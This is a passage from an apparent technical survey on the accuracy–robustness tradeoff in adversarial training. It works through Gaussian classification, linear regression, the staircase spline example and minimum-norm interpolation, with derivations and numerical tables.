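For the second, each weight should have the same sign as its μᵢ or be zero, so the numerator is the sum of |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε). As with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, a coordinate with |μᵢ| below ε should get a weight of zero. For the remaining coordinates, the best weights are proportional to |μᵢ| − ε. Together this gives

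wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. It moves every mean towards zero by ε and removes those that are smaller than ε.

Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 1 and 100 others have a mean of 0.2. The most accurate rule uses all of them. Since ‖μ‖₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24, its standard accuracy is Φ(2.24) = 98.7%. An attack with ε = 0.2 lowers its average margin from 5 to 0.8, and its robust accuracy is 64.0%. Soft thresholding removes the 100 weak coordinates, which lowers standard accuracy to Φ(1) = 84.1% but raises robust accuracy to Φ(0.8) = 78.8%.

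| ε | Most accurate rule, robust accuracy | Most robust rule, robust accuracy | Most robust rule, standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | 96.1% | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.10 | 90.3% | 91.1% | 98.4% |
| 0.15 | 79.6% | 83.8% | 97.0% |
| 0.20 | 64.0% | 78.8% | 84.1% |

The most robust rule loses less than two percentage points of standard accuracy for ε up to 0.15, then another 13 as ε approaches the mean of the weak coordinates.

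Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that soft thresholding is the best linear rule, including when one class is more common. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) contains a proof, adapted from Dan and colleagues, that no nonlinear classifier does better. In the example, the adversary can move every coordinate by 0.2 towards the other class. The means become 0.8 and 0, so the weak coordinates carry no information. The Bayes classifier for the shifted data then has an accuracy of Φ(0.8), and the soft-thresholding rule matches it.

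With unlimited data, adversarial training finds this rule. For equally common classes, Dobriban and colleagues proved that the linear classifier that minimizes the worst-case logistic loss has the same weights, up to scale, as the one with the lowest robust error. This holds because a linear rule's margin is normally distributed, with a spread that depends only on the length of its weights. Among rules with weights of the same length, the one with the highest average worst-case margin therefore minimizes any loss that falls as the margin grows.

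Under an ℓ2 attack, the same data show no conflict. The adversary can then lower the margin by ε‖w‖₂, and

robust accuracy = Φ( w·μ / ‖w‖₂ − ε )

An ℓ2 attack subtracts the same ε for every choice of weights, so the most accurate rule is also the most robust one. This is true even for strong attacks. Moving all 101 coordinates by 0.2 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 2.01. If the adversary can use any perturbation of that length, the best robust accuracy is only 58.9%, but the rule that achieves it still has a standard accuracy of 98.7%. The ℓ∞ adversary creates a conflict between accuracy and robustness because it can attack many weak coordinates at once without weakening its attack on the strong one.

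### Rare classes and a third class

The ℓ2 result depends on the two classes being equally common. If a share π of inputs belongs to the positive class, Dobriban and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the most robust of all classifiers as

predict +1 if (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)(x·μ) > ½ ln((1 − π)/π)

for any ε below ‖μ‖₂. The most accurate classifier has the same form with ε = 0. An attack therefore has the same effect as moving the classes closer together, and when the evidence is weaker, the best guess depends more on which class is common.

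In one example, ‖μ‖₂ = 1, ε = 0.5 and 20% of inputs belong to the positive class. The threshold for x·μ doubles from 0.69 for the most accurate rule to 1.39 for the most robust one. By the formulas, this change lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6% and raises the standard error from 11.2% to 13.7%. All of the added standard error comes from the rare positive class, where accuracy on unperturbed inputs falls from 62% to 35%. Accuracy on the common class rises from 95% to 99%.

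With three classes, a conflict can occur even if the classes are equally common. Let their means be −1, 0 and 1 on a line, again with variance 1. The most accurate rule has boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard error of 41.1%. Dobriban and colleagues' formulas imply that these boundaries are also the most robust up to an ε of about 0.09. Beyond that, the most robust rule never predicts the middle class, and the standard error jumps to 43.9%. This rule gets every input from the middle class wrong, but its only boundary is farther from the other two classes' means. Dobriban and colleagues proved that it is the most robust rule among those that divide the line into one interval per class, and they conjecture that it is the most robust of all classifiers.

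### Unequal variances

The classes in these examples also have the same variance in every direction. If the variances differ, an ℓ2 attack causes a conflict even between two equally common classes, as in the Gaussian problem that Ilyas and colleagues analysed. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses an exact form of the most robust rule, building on earlier results by Dan and colleagues and others. For a covariance matrix Σ and perturbations of ℓ2 length up to ρ, the weights are

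w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ chosen so that τ‖w‖₂ = ρ

The rule adds an amount τ to every variance. Without an adversary, τ is zero and the rule is the most accurate one. As ρ increases, τ grows, and the directions with the lowest variance again lose the largest share of their weight.

The two coordinates in the earlier example have means 1 and 0.2 and variances 1 and 0.01. For ρ = 0.2, τ is about 0.094, so the rule uses a variance for the second coordinate that is about ten times its true value. Robust accuracy rises from 67.2% to 82.5%, and standard accuracy falls from 98.7% to 91.8%. Standard accuracy does not fall if all the directions in which the class means differ have the same variance, because adding τ then changes only the length of w.

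Kumano extends this to in-context learning, in which a transformer network receives a few labelled examples (demonstrations) along with the input and adapts its answer to them without changing its parameters. The theory uses simplified transformers with linear attention. Each task is a pair of Gaussian classes with the same μ and Σ but randomly rotated coordinate axes, so the network must infer the rotation from the demonstrations. The adversary perturbs only the input to be classified, not the demonstrations.

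Kumano proved that adversarial training on many such tasks produces a transformer that approaches the lowest possible robust error on new tasks, provided it has at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among the directions that separate the classes. With unlimited tasks and demonstrations, however, the transformer's standard error exceeds the minimum by a fixed positive amount whenever there is an adversary and at least two of these variances differ. The formula for w gives this amount exactly, and it is about 7 percentage points in the example with two coordinates.

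Another of Kumano's theorems resembles the sample requirement of Schmidt and colleagues. In its setting, the length of the class means grows like √d, and the attack is strong enough to cancel all but a bounded part of that length. The transformer then needs one demonstration for standard prediction and on the order of √d for robust prediction to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error.

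Adversarial training of ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, which is within the variation between runs, and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. Photographs are not Gaussian, so these drops in standard accuracy may have a different cause from the one in the theorem.

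Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, analysed linear classifiers trained on a limited sample, with the number of examples n in a fixed ratio to the number of coordinates d as both grow. Their model divides the coordinates into blocks with different properties and lets the geometry of the attack differ from that of the data. They derived exact formulas for the result of adversarial training with a broad family of losses, and found that having several types of feature is crucial to how it performs when n/d is large. This is consistent with the formulas for unlimited data. If all coordinates have the same mean and variance, soft thresholding changes only the length of w, and the most robust rule is also the most accurate. Tanner and colleagues also found that defending the non-robust features during training is advantageous,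 and that protecting all features equally is an effective defence.

### Linear regression

In regression a conflict arises even when all coordinates are alike. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, considered outputs of the form y = x·θ₀ plus normal noise with variance σ₀². The p coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables, and the adversary may move x by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. For a model that predicts x·θ, the standard error, here a squared error, is

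S = σ₀² + ‖θ − θ₀‖₂²

The worst perturbation moves x along θ and enlarges the absolute error |y − x·θ| by ε‖θ‖₂. Squaring and averaging gives

robust error = S + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖₂ · √S + ε²‖θ‖₂²

A shorter θ makes the model less sensitive to the attack. Among all θ of a given length, the one closest to θ₀ points in the same direction, so the best compromises between standard and robust error are scaled-down copies of θ₀. Shrinking θ₀ by a small fraction s raises the standard error in proportion to s² but lowers the robust error in proportion to s, so some shrinkage reduces the robust error however weak the adversary is.

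With ‖θ₀‖₂ = 1, σ₀ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the most robust model has about 52% of the length of θ₀. Its robust error is 1.76, compared with 2.05 for θ₀, but its standard error is 1.23, compared with 1 for θ₀.

Moving x by δ in this problem changes the expected output by δ·θ₀, so the perturbations are not label-preserving. The robust error still compares the prediction with the original y, so it penalizes a model that predicts this change correctly. This is why the true θ₀ is not the most robust choice.

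Javanmard and colleagues also calculated the exact errors of adversarial training with n examples, when n and p grow in a fixed ratio. These errors come from an optimization over five numbers, which a computer solves quickly, and they closely matched simulations with p = 1,000. As n/p grows, adversarial training approaches the best possible tradeoffs between the two errors.

With fewer examples than parameters (n < p), adversarial training with a small or moderate ε lowers the standard error. The benefit fades as n/p rises above 1. At n/p = 10, the standard error stays almost flat for very small ε, then rises rapidly as ε grows.

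A simpler calculation, shrinking a least-squares estimate, shows why. Least squares, the usual way to fit a linear model, overfits the noise when there are few examples, and shrinking its estimate reduces this error. In the example with ‖θ₀‖₂ = σ₀ = 1 and many parameters, halving the estimate lowers the standard error from 2.0 to 1.5 at two examples per parameter. At ten examples per parameter, the estimate contains little noise, and halving it raises the error from 1.11 to 1.28. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) connects adversarial training more generally with such shrinkage methods and with minimum-norm interpolation, which picks the shortest parameter vector that fits the data exactly.

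Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in their image experiments. If a shortage of data caused the loss of accuracy, we would expect the opposite. But Javanmard and colleagues' adversary changes the correct output, so their result does not rule out a data shortage as the cause when perturbations preserve the label.

### When more data lowers standard accuracy

More training data can even make an adversarially trained classifier less accurate than it was before. This happens in the earlier example with one strong and 100 weak coordinates at ε = 0.2. Dobriban and colleagues showed that, for the linear loss −y(w·x) and weights of limited length, adversarial training soft-thresholds the average of the training examples yᵢxᵢ instead of the true mean μ. Approximate standard accuracies are then:

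| Training examples | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95% | 92% |
| 100 | 98% | 93% |
| 400 | 99% | 91% |
| 2,500 | 99% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 86% |
| Unlimited | 99% | 84% |

With 100 examples, about half the weak coordinates have observed means above 0.2 by chance, so they keep some weight and contribute to standard accuracy. With more data, the observed means settle near 0.2, and soft thresholding shrinks them to almost zero. The additional data also raise robust accuracy, which adversarial training is designed to improve, from about 64% to 79%. With unlimited data, the logistic loss leads to the same rule, so the final 84% does not depend on using a linear loss.

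Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied this effect with the same loss, but limited the size of each weight separately. They measured the expected loss on unperturbed data, not the error rate, and described three regimes:

- With a weak adversary, where ε is well below every coordinate's mean, more data always lowers the loss.
- With a medium adversary, where ε is only slightly below the means, the loss first falls, then rises, and finally falls again.
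- With a strong adversary, where ε is at least as large as every mean, the loss rises with more data, except perhaps at the very beginning.

A single coordinate with mean μ, standard deviation σ and a maximum weight of 1 is enough to examine these regimes. Adversarial training gives the coordinate the weight +1 if the average of yᵢxᵢ is above ε, −1 if it is below −ε, and 0 in between. The expected loss on unperturbed data is therefore

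−μ · [ P(average > ε) − P(average < −ε) ]

where the average has mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. For μ = 1 and σ = 2, this gives:

| Training examples | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.37 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.32 |
| 4 | −0.62 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| 16 | −0.84 | −0.58 | −0.16 |
| 100 | −0.99 | −0.69 | −0.01 |

The columns for ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.5 match what Min and colleagues describe for weak and strong adversaries. With a strong adversary, the coordinate receives weight only when the average is unusually high, which becomes rarer with more data.

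The formula does not reproduce the temporary rise for a medium adversary. Whenever ε is below μ, more data makes the average more likely to be above ε and less likely to be below −ε, so the loss can only fall. A temporary rise would appear if training reversed the sign of the weight, instead of setting it to zero, when the average lies between −ε and ε. But a reversed weight does not minimize the robust loss that Min and colleagues define, so their second regime looks doubtful for this problem.

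They also constructed a problem in which more data increases the actual number of mistakes. The inputs lie in N columns, each with one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a boundary height for each column. Where the training data do not affect the boundary, it stays at zero and classifies both points correctly. If ε is larger than 2μ, protecting a positive training point requires a boundary so low that it misclassifies the negative point in the same column. Each column in the training set thus contributes one misclassified point out of two, so the standard error is half the share of columns seen in training and approaches 50% as the data grow.

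An adversary this strong can move a point past its counterpart in the other class. Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that this does not happen with whole photographs at the usual ε. Individual weak features of a photograph could still be in the strong-adversary regime, like the 100 weak coordinates, while other features remain usable.

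## The staircase problem of Raghunathan and colleagues (2019)

In the problems described so far, standard accuracy falls because the adversary can destroy evidence about the label or because the hypothesis class excludes the robust functions. Raghunathan and colleagues removed both causes and asked whether adversarial training can still raise the standard error when the true function is robust, the hypothesis class contains it, and the training loss is convex. Every local minimum of a convex loss is global, so an optimizer cannot get stuck at a worse one.

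Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can lower accuracy on unperturbed data, provided the training sample is small. Their example is a regression problem with one input coordinate, in which the true function looks like a staircase.

### Building the staircase

The most common inputs are the whole numbers 0, 1, …, s − 1, which serve as anchor points. Each training example comes about in three steps:

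1. Draw an anchor i.
2. With probability 1 − δ, set x = i. Otherwise set x to one of the two neighbours, i − ε or i + ε, with equal probability. Here δ is close to zero and ε is below ½.
3. Set y = m·i + σv, where v is standard normal noise.

The true function f\* rounds x to the nearest anchor and multiplies by the slope m. With m = 1, it is a staircase with steps of height 1. This staircase matches the line y = x at the anchors, so the steps are visible only at the rare neighbours.

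The adversary may replace x with any of the three points i − ε, i and i + ε around its anchor i. All three have the same correct output, so the perturbations are label-preserving. The sets for different anchors do not overlap, so a function can be constant on each set and still rise from one anchor to the next. On the line with alternating labels, the perturbation sets do overlap, and a function that is constant on every set must be constant everywhere.

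The first five anchors get a weight of 1/5 each and each later one gets 0.01, before rescaling so that the total is 1. With ten anchors, each of the first five has a probability of 19% and each of the others slightly less than 1%. Raghunathan and colleagues chose these weights to exaggerate the effect at small sample sizes.

The learner fits a cubic spline, a curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. There is a knot at every possible input, which makes the curves flexible enough to pass through all 3s points of the staircase. Standard training minimizes

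Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ ∫ f″(t)² dt

The integral measures how much the curve bends and is zero for a straight line. The number λ sets how strongly training avoids bending. Adversarial training replaces each squared error with the largest one in the perturbation set and keeps the penalty:

Σ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of (f(x′) − yᵢ)² + λ ∫ f″(t)² dt

Both expressions are convex in the spline's coefficients. The first has a closed-form solution, and Raghunathan and colleagues solved the second with general software for convex problems.

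### The same answer with unlimited data

With enough data, both methods learn the staircase. The argument compares f\* with any other function f, using expected losses over the whole distribution:

robust loss of f ≥ standard loss of f ≥ standard loss of f\* = robust loss of f\*

The first inequality holds because the adversary may leave the input alone. The second holds because f\* gives the average output for each input, which minimizes the expected squared error. The final equality holds because f\* has the same value throughout each perturbation set, so perturbing the input does not change the loss. So f\* minimizes both losses. For a fixed λ, the penalty's influence also vanishes as the number of examples grows, because the sum of the losses grows with that number and the penalty does not.

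Raghunathan and colleagues prove a similar result for classification. It holds as long as no perturbation changes which label is most probable, even if it changes the probabilities.

Any loss of standard accuracy in this problem must therefore come from the limited sample. In the Gaussian example with one strong and 100 weak coordinates, by contrast, the loss is largest with unlimited data.

### A small sample worked by hand

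Suppose there are ten anchors, with m = 1, ε = 0.1 and no noise, and the sample contains only the five common ones, 0 to 4. Suppose also that λ is small enough for both curves to fit their training data exactly.

Standard training returns the line y = x, which passes through all five points without bending. The line is also correct at anchors 5 to 9, which are not in the training data. It is wrong only at the neighbours, where it is off by 0.1. If neighbours make up 1% of inputs, its standard error is δε² = 0.0001.

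The adversarially trained curve must equal i at i − 0.1, i and i + 0.1. The curve that does this with the least bending is almost level around each anchor and climbs steeply in between. There are no data beyond 4.1, and further bending would add to the penalty, so the curve continues in a straight line with a slope of 0.03 instead of 1. It predicts 4.16 at anchor 9.

Adding a single example at anchor 8 helps a great deal, but the curve now has to leave the step at 4 and reach the step at 8 almost level. It takes an S-shape between them, too low at 5 and too high at 7:

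| Anchor | True value and standard estimate | Robust estimate, trained on 0–4 | Robust estimate, trained on 0–4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.03 | 4.60 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.06 | 6.01 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.09 | 7.42 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.12 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.16 | 8.01 |
| Standard error | about 0.0001 | about 0.49 | about 0.013 |

Everything that adversarial training adds here is correct, because the true function is level around each anchor. But the data leave most of the curve undetermined, and the preference for little bending determines the rest. When the curve is fitted to the anchors alone, this preference happens to give the right values at unseen anchors, but it gives the wrong ones once the level steps are added.

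With ten anchors, the spline has 32 coefficients. Five sampled anchors impose 15 conditions on the robust curve, and the penalty determines the remaining 17 degrees of freedom. Once all ten anchors are in the sample, 30 conditions fix the curve's value at every input that can occur, so the penalty no longer affects the standard error.

Rounding each input to the nearest anchor first, the same remedy as in Nakkiran's majority vote, would even make the standard line a perfect robust predictor. Averaging the line's three outputs in each perturbation set has the same effect, because the errors at i − ε and i + ε cancel. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) shows more generally that if a group of symmetries, such as rotations, changes neither the true function nor the data distribution, averaging any predictor over the group never raises its expected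 squared error.

This does not contradict the staircase example, because the theorem compares one predictor with its own average, whereas adversarial training fits a new curve. Also, rounding works only because the perturbation sets are separate and known. The ℓ∞ perturbation sets of photographs overlap and have no anchor to round to.

### What the simulations found

Raghunathan and colleagues drew random training sets of different sizes, with noisy outputs, and compared the test errors of the two estimators. They illustrate the results with a small sample of 40 examples and a large one of 25,000.

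In the small sample, standard training gave a nearly straight line, and adversarial training gave a staircase that generalized poorly. With ten anchors and the weights above, a sample of 40 contains on average fewer than two of the five rare anchors, and 14% of such samples contain none. The last two columns of the table therefore show typical cases for the robust estimator.

As the sample grew, the difference in standard error narrowed and then reversed, leaving adversarial training with the lower error. This happened because adversarial training is given information that standard training must learn from rare examples. Suppose again that neighbours make up 1% of inputs. A rare anchor turns up about once in 105 examples, so a thousand examples almost certainly include every anchor. A particular neighbour of a rare anchor turns up only about once in 21,000 examples. Adversarial training can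 complete the staircase without that neighbour in the sample, while standard training needs an example of it. This is consistent with the results at n = 25,000, where both estimators had low errors and the standard one was still slightly worse.

The effect was modest. Raghunathan and colleagues plot results for up to about 1,000 examples, and the difference in mean squared error stays below about 0.025 in that range. The gap between training and test error followed almost the same curve as the test error, so the harm came from poor standard generalization rather than a poor fit to the training data. Adversarial training did achieve its purpose of lowering robust test error, and it did so at every sample size.

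Raghunathan and colleagues also found a similar loss of standard accuracy in small samples when they used ordinary data augmentation, which adds random members of the perturbation set rather than worst-case ones. Their 2020 paper examined the effect of adding a single point to a training set that again consisted of anchors 0 to 4. Adding another anchor left the standard line unchanged, but adding a correctly labelled neighbour could change the curve's direction beyond the data, and neighbours near the edge of the sample did the most damage. In the worked example, adding the point (4.1, 4) changes the slope beyond the data from 1 to −0.05, which lowers the prediction at anchor 9 from 9 to 3.75.

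### Choosing the penalty

For each sample size, Raghunathan and colleagues searched over values of λ and kept the one with the lowest test error, separately for each estimator. The harm from adversarial training is therefore not just the result of using a λ that suits standard training. Neither method could be tuned this way without access to the test distribution.

This procedure makes the result harder to explain than it first appears. In the noise-free example, a very large λ forces both curves to be straight. The best straight line under the robust loss is again y = x, because shifting or tilting it increases the worst-case errors at the sampled anchors by more than a gentler slope could reduce them. Both methods then have the same standard error of 0.0001. The robust estimator is no longer robust, since the adversary can cause an error of 0.1 at every anchor, but a search based only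 on standard error would not penalize this.

The search should therefore choose very stiff robust curves for small samples, but in the simulations the robust curves bent more than the standard ones at every sample size. The paper does not report which values of λ the search covered, or the values of δ, ε and σ. A wider search might have reduced the gap. A weaker but still interesting conflict would remain: with few examples, this learner can have a low standard error or a low robust error, but not both, even though f\* has both.

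### The staircase without a slope

When m = 0, the true function is zero everywhere, so it is still robust but is now also a straight line. Raghunathan and colleagues kept everything else the same and found that adversarial training had the lower standard error at every sample size they tried. The advantage was at most about 0.0015 in squared error, much smaller than the largest harm with m = 1.

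The flattening that caused the harm now helps. Suppose the sample contains only anchors 0 and 1, and noise has changed their outputs to −0.1 and 0.1. Standard training with a small λ draws a line through both points and predicts 1.7 at anchor 9, where the true value is 0. Adversarial training has to make the curve nearly level around each anchor, so the curve continues with a slope below 0.01 and reaches only 0.15 at anchor 9.

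With m = 0 and no noise, both methods learn the true function from a single example, so adversarial training has nothing to improve. With m = 1, adversarial training does harm even without noise, as in the table. For slopes in between, flattening the curve hides a real trend, which does more harm the steeper the staircase is, but it also suppresses false trends, which helps more the noisier the outputs are.

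Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that robustness to label-preserving perturbations helps a learner if the robust functions are simple. If they are complex, a robust learner may need more examples to generalize well than one that can fit a simple, non-robust function. A function counts as simple if the penalty favours it, which in this problem means that it bends little. The hypothesis class in the staircase problem includes the complex robust functions, so the learner only needs enough data to find the right one, whereas in Nakkiran's problems the class excludes them.

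The lesson would apply to image networks if robust classifiers were more complex than merely accurate ones. Li and Li's worst-case bounds concern the number of parameters, whereas the result in the staircase problem depends on whether training tends to produce the accurate, fragile function rather than the robust one. Nobody can express this tendency as a simple formula for deep networks.

### What the example establishes

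The staircase problem shows that, contrary to intuition, correct information about the true function does not always help a learner. Raghunathan and colleagues had compared adversarial training, which uses such information, to the Lasso, a regression method that benefits from the correct assumption that most coefficients are zero.

Because the staircase problem is convex, optimization failure cannot explain the harm there. Adversarial training of a neural network is not convex, and the difficulty of the inner search may still contribute to the loss of accuracy. The example shows that accuracy can fall without optimization difficulties, but not how much of the loss in real networks arises this way. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 also narrowed with more training images, which fits the example but is far from a test of its mechanism.

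The 2019 paper also does not prove that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed data. Its theorems cover only unlimited data, where there is no such loss, and the rest of its evidence comes from simulations with one input coordinate and one kind of penalty.

The 2020 paper gives a proof for a simplified staircase. The neighbours now fill a short interval to the right of each anchor, the outputs have no noise, and both estimators must fit their data exactly, so λ no longer has to be chosen. The robust estimator must be constant across each training example's interval, so it stays exactly level beyond the last sampled step. For a staircase with s steps, the upper half has a total probability of c/s, where c is a constant below 1, and the number of examples grows in proportion to s.

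For example, if s = 100, c = ½ and n = 100, inputs from the upper half make up 0.5% of the distribution, and there is a 61% chance that the sample contains none of them. In that case the robust estimate is too low by at least 1 on the first step of the upper half and by at least 50 on the last. Its standard error is at least 4.3, even though 99.5% of inputs come from the lower half. The sample almost certainly contains only anchors, because the theorem makes the other inputs extremely rare, so the standard estimator returns the straight line with practically zero error. As s grows, the robust estimator's expected standard error increases at least in proportion to s, while the standard estimator's shrinks towards zero.

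The theorem shows that the harm is real, though under conditions chosen to make it large. The same paper also gives an exact condition for harm in linear regression with any number of coordinates. The harm still depends on the penalty, and the paper attributes it to a mismatch between the norm that training minimizes and the distribution of the inputs. It also identifies cases in which correct extra data never cause harm.

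Later work on data augmentation finds similar harm. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) analyses ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the parameter vector, when a group of symmetries leaves the true function unchanged. Augmentation always helps when there are fewer parameters than examples. With more parameters than examples, it can do harm, particularly when the features that the symmetries leave unchanged are strongly correlated with those they alter. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) likewise finds that augmentation based on symmetries may generalize poorly when a model has more parameters than examples. Neither analysis involves an adversary or a staircase, so they suggest that the harm occurs in a wider class of problems, in which many functions fit the data and adding correct examples changes which one the learner prefers.

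## Minimum-norm linear regression: how correct extra data can raise the error

In the staircase problem, correct extra points raised the standard error because the learning method was biased toward curves that bend little. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues found the same effect in a simpler model, linear regression without noise. There they derived an exact formula for the change in standard error, for any training set and any added points.

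### The model

Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its output is y = x·θ\*, without noise, where θ\* is a fixed vector of true parameters. The learner has fewer training examples than parameters and uses minimum-norm interpolation, which returns the shortest θ that fits the data exactly. We call this θ the standard solution. Gradient descent on the squared error converges to it when started from zero, even without an explicit penalty on the length of θ.

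The augmented solution is the shortest vector that fits both the training examples and some extra examples. In adversarial training, the extra examples are perturbed copies of the training inputs. A perturbation δ is label-preserving here if δ·θ\* = 0.

The standard error is the average of (x·θ − x·θ\*)² over new inputs, which equals

(θ − θ\*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ\*)

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. If the coordinates have mean zero and are uncorrelated, Σ contains their variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula then multiplies each squared parameter error by the variance of its coordinate and adds up the results. An error in a parameter therefore costs more if its coordinate varies a lot.

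### One training example and one perturbed copy

Let θ\* = (1, −1, 0), and let the only training input be (1, 0, 0), with label 1. This training point fixes the first parameter at 1 and leaves the other two free, so the standard solution is (1, 0, 0).

Perturbing the input by (1, 1, 1) gives (2, 1, 1). The true output is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, so the perturbation preserves the label. Fitting both examples requires the second and third parameters to add up to −1. The shortest such vector splits this sum equally, so the augmented solution is (1, −½, −½).

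Suppose the second coordinate has variance 1 and the third has variance 9. The variance of the first coordinate doesn't matter, because both solutions get the first parameter right.

| | Parameters | Squared length | Squared distance from θ\* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard solution | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Augmented solution | (1, −½, −½) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| True parameters | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

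The augmented solution is closer to the true parameters but predicts worse, because half of the correction went to the third parameter. That parameter was already right, and errors in it add nine times as much to the prediction error.

A smaller perturbation, such as (0.001, 0.001, 0.001), leads to the same augmented solution, because an exact fit still requires the last two parameters to add up to −1.

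The size of the perturbation affects the robust error. Suppose the adversary may add or subtract (1, 1, 1), and the second coordinate follows a normal distribution. The standard solution then has a robust error of 3.6. The perturbation does not change the augmented solution's predictions, so its robust error stays at 2.5. The extra example therefore raises the standard error but lowers the robust error. If the adversary can move the input only half as far, the standard solution's robust error is about 2.05, and the extra example raises both errors.

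The example that Raghunathan and colleagues give in their paper is slightly different. Its training input is (0, 0, 1), and the added input is (1, 1, 0), which has a correct label but is not a small perturbation of the training input. The extra point tells the learner the sum of the first two parameters, and the shortest solution gives half of the sum to each. If the coordinates have variances λ₁ and λ₂ and the sum θ₁\* + θ₂\* is positive, the standard error rises exactly when

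λ₂(θ₁\* − 3θ₂\*) > λ₁(3θ₁\* − θ₂\*)

When θ₂\* is zero, this means the second variance must be more than three times the first. For the perturbed copy above, the third variance must likewise be more than three times the second. The two examples behave alike because only the part of an added input that is perpendicular to the training inputs provides new information. If the training labels are not all zero, this part can point in any direction even when the perturbation preserves the label, because the rest of the perturbation can offset its effect on the output. In (1, 1, 1), for example, the first coordinate raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1.

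### The exact change in standard error

The standard solution θ is the projection of θ\* onto the space spanned by the training inputs. The data determine the parameters within that space, and any component orthogonal to it would increase the norm without changing the fit. The error θ\* − θ is therefore the part of θ\* that the data don't determine.

Extra data determine some of this part. Let v be what they newly determine and w what remains undetermined. These two vectors are perpendicular, and

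error of the standard solution = v + w

error of the augmented solution = w

The two standard errors are (v + w)ᵀΣ(v + w) and wᵀΣw. Subtracting the second from the first gives Theorem 1 of Raghunathan and colleagues:

reduction in standard error = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The first term is the benefit of learning v and is never negative. The second term is twice the average of (x·w)(x·v), so it is negative if v and w tend to cause prediction errors of opposite sign on the same input. These errors then partly cancel in the standard solution. Fitting the extra data removes the error from v, so it no longer offsets the error from w.

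In the example, v = (0, −½, −½) and w = (0, −½, ½). They cancel in the third coordinate, so the standard solution has the correct third parameter. The benefit is ¼ + 9/4 = 2.5, and the second term is 2(¼ − 9/4) = −4. The reduction is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which matches the rise in error from 1 to 2.5.

Since v and w are perpendicular, the squared distance from θ\* falls from ‖v‖² + ‖w‖² to ‖w‖², so correct extra data never move the solution farther from the true parameters. They can raise the standard error only because it weights some directions more heavily than others.

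### When extra data are safe

Corollary 1 gives three conditions, each of which is enough to rule out harm:

- **Σ is the identity matrix.** All directions then have the same variance, and 2wᵀΣv is zero because v and w are perpendicular. Training minimizes the same measure of length that determines the standard error.
- **The training inputs and extra inputs span the whole space.** Nothing remains undetermined, so w is zero and the augmented solution is θ\*.
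- **There is one extra point, and it lies along an eigenvector of Σ.** An eigenvector is a direction that Σ stretches without turning. With uncorrelated coordinates of different variances, the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes.

The third condition should apply to the part of the extra point perpendicular to the training inputs, which must be an eigenvector, as the paper's appendix states. In the example, perturbing the training input by (1, 1, 0) instead of (1, 1, 1) satisfies this condition. The perturbed copy then fixes the second parameter at −1 and leaves the third at zero, so the learner finds θ\* exactly. Of two label-preserving perturbations of the same input, one can therefore remove the whole error while the other more than doubles it.

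The first condition suggests fixing the problem by changing the learner's preference instead of the data. If the learner weighted each squared parameter by the variance of its coordinate, it would minimize θ₂² + 9θ₃² in the example. It would choose θ₂ = −0.9 and θ₃ = −0.1, and the extra point would lower the standard error from 1 to 0.1. The learner would need to know Σ, but it can estimate Σ from unlabeled inputs.

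A single extra point also cannot raise the standard error if the largest eigenvalue of Σ is at most twice the smallest and the undetermined part of θ\* is an eigenvector of Σ. But only equal variances in all directions rule out an increase in every case. Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that whenever Σ has unequal eigenvalues, the standard error rises for some combination of training data, extra data and true parameters.

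### Harm requires a complex true function

Proposition 1 connects the harm to the length of θ\*, which serves as a measure of its complexity. If extra data raise the standard error by more than c, then

‖θ\*‖² − ‖standard solution‖² > γc

where γ is a positive number that depends on the inputs and on Σ but not on θ\*.

This holds because the increase in standard error cannot exceed the augmented solution's total error, wᵀΣw, which is at most ‖w‖² times the largest eigenvalue of Σ. In turn, ‖w‖² is at most ‖v + w‖², which equals the difference in squared length on the left. So γ can be one divided by the largest eigenvalue. In the example, the difference in squared length is 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 9 (assuming the first variance is at most 9), so the bound is 9 and the actual increase was 1.5.

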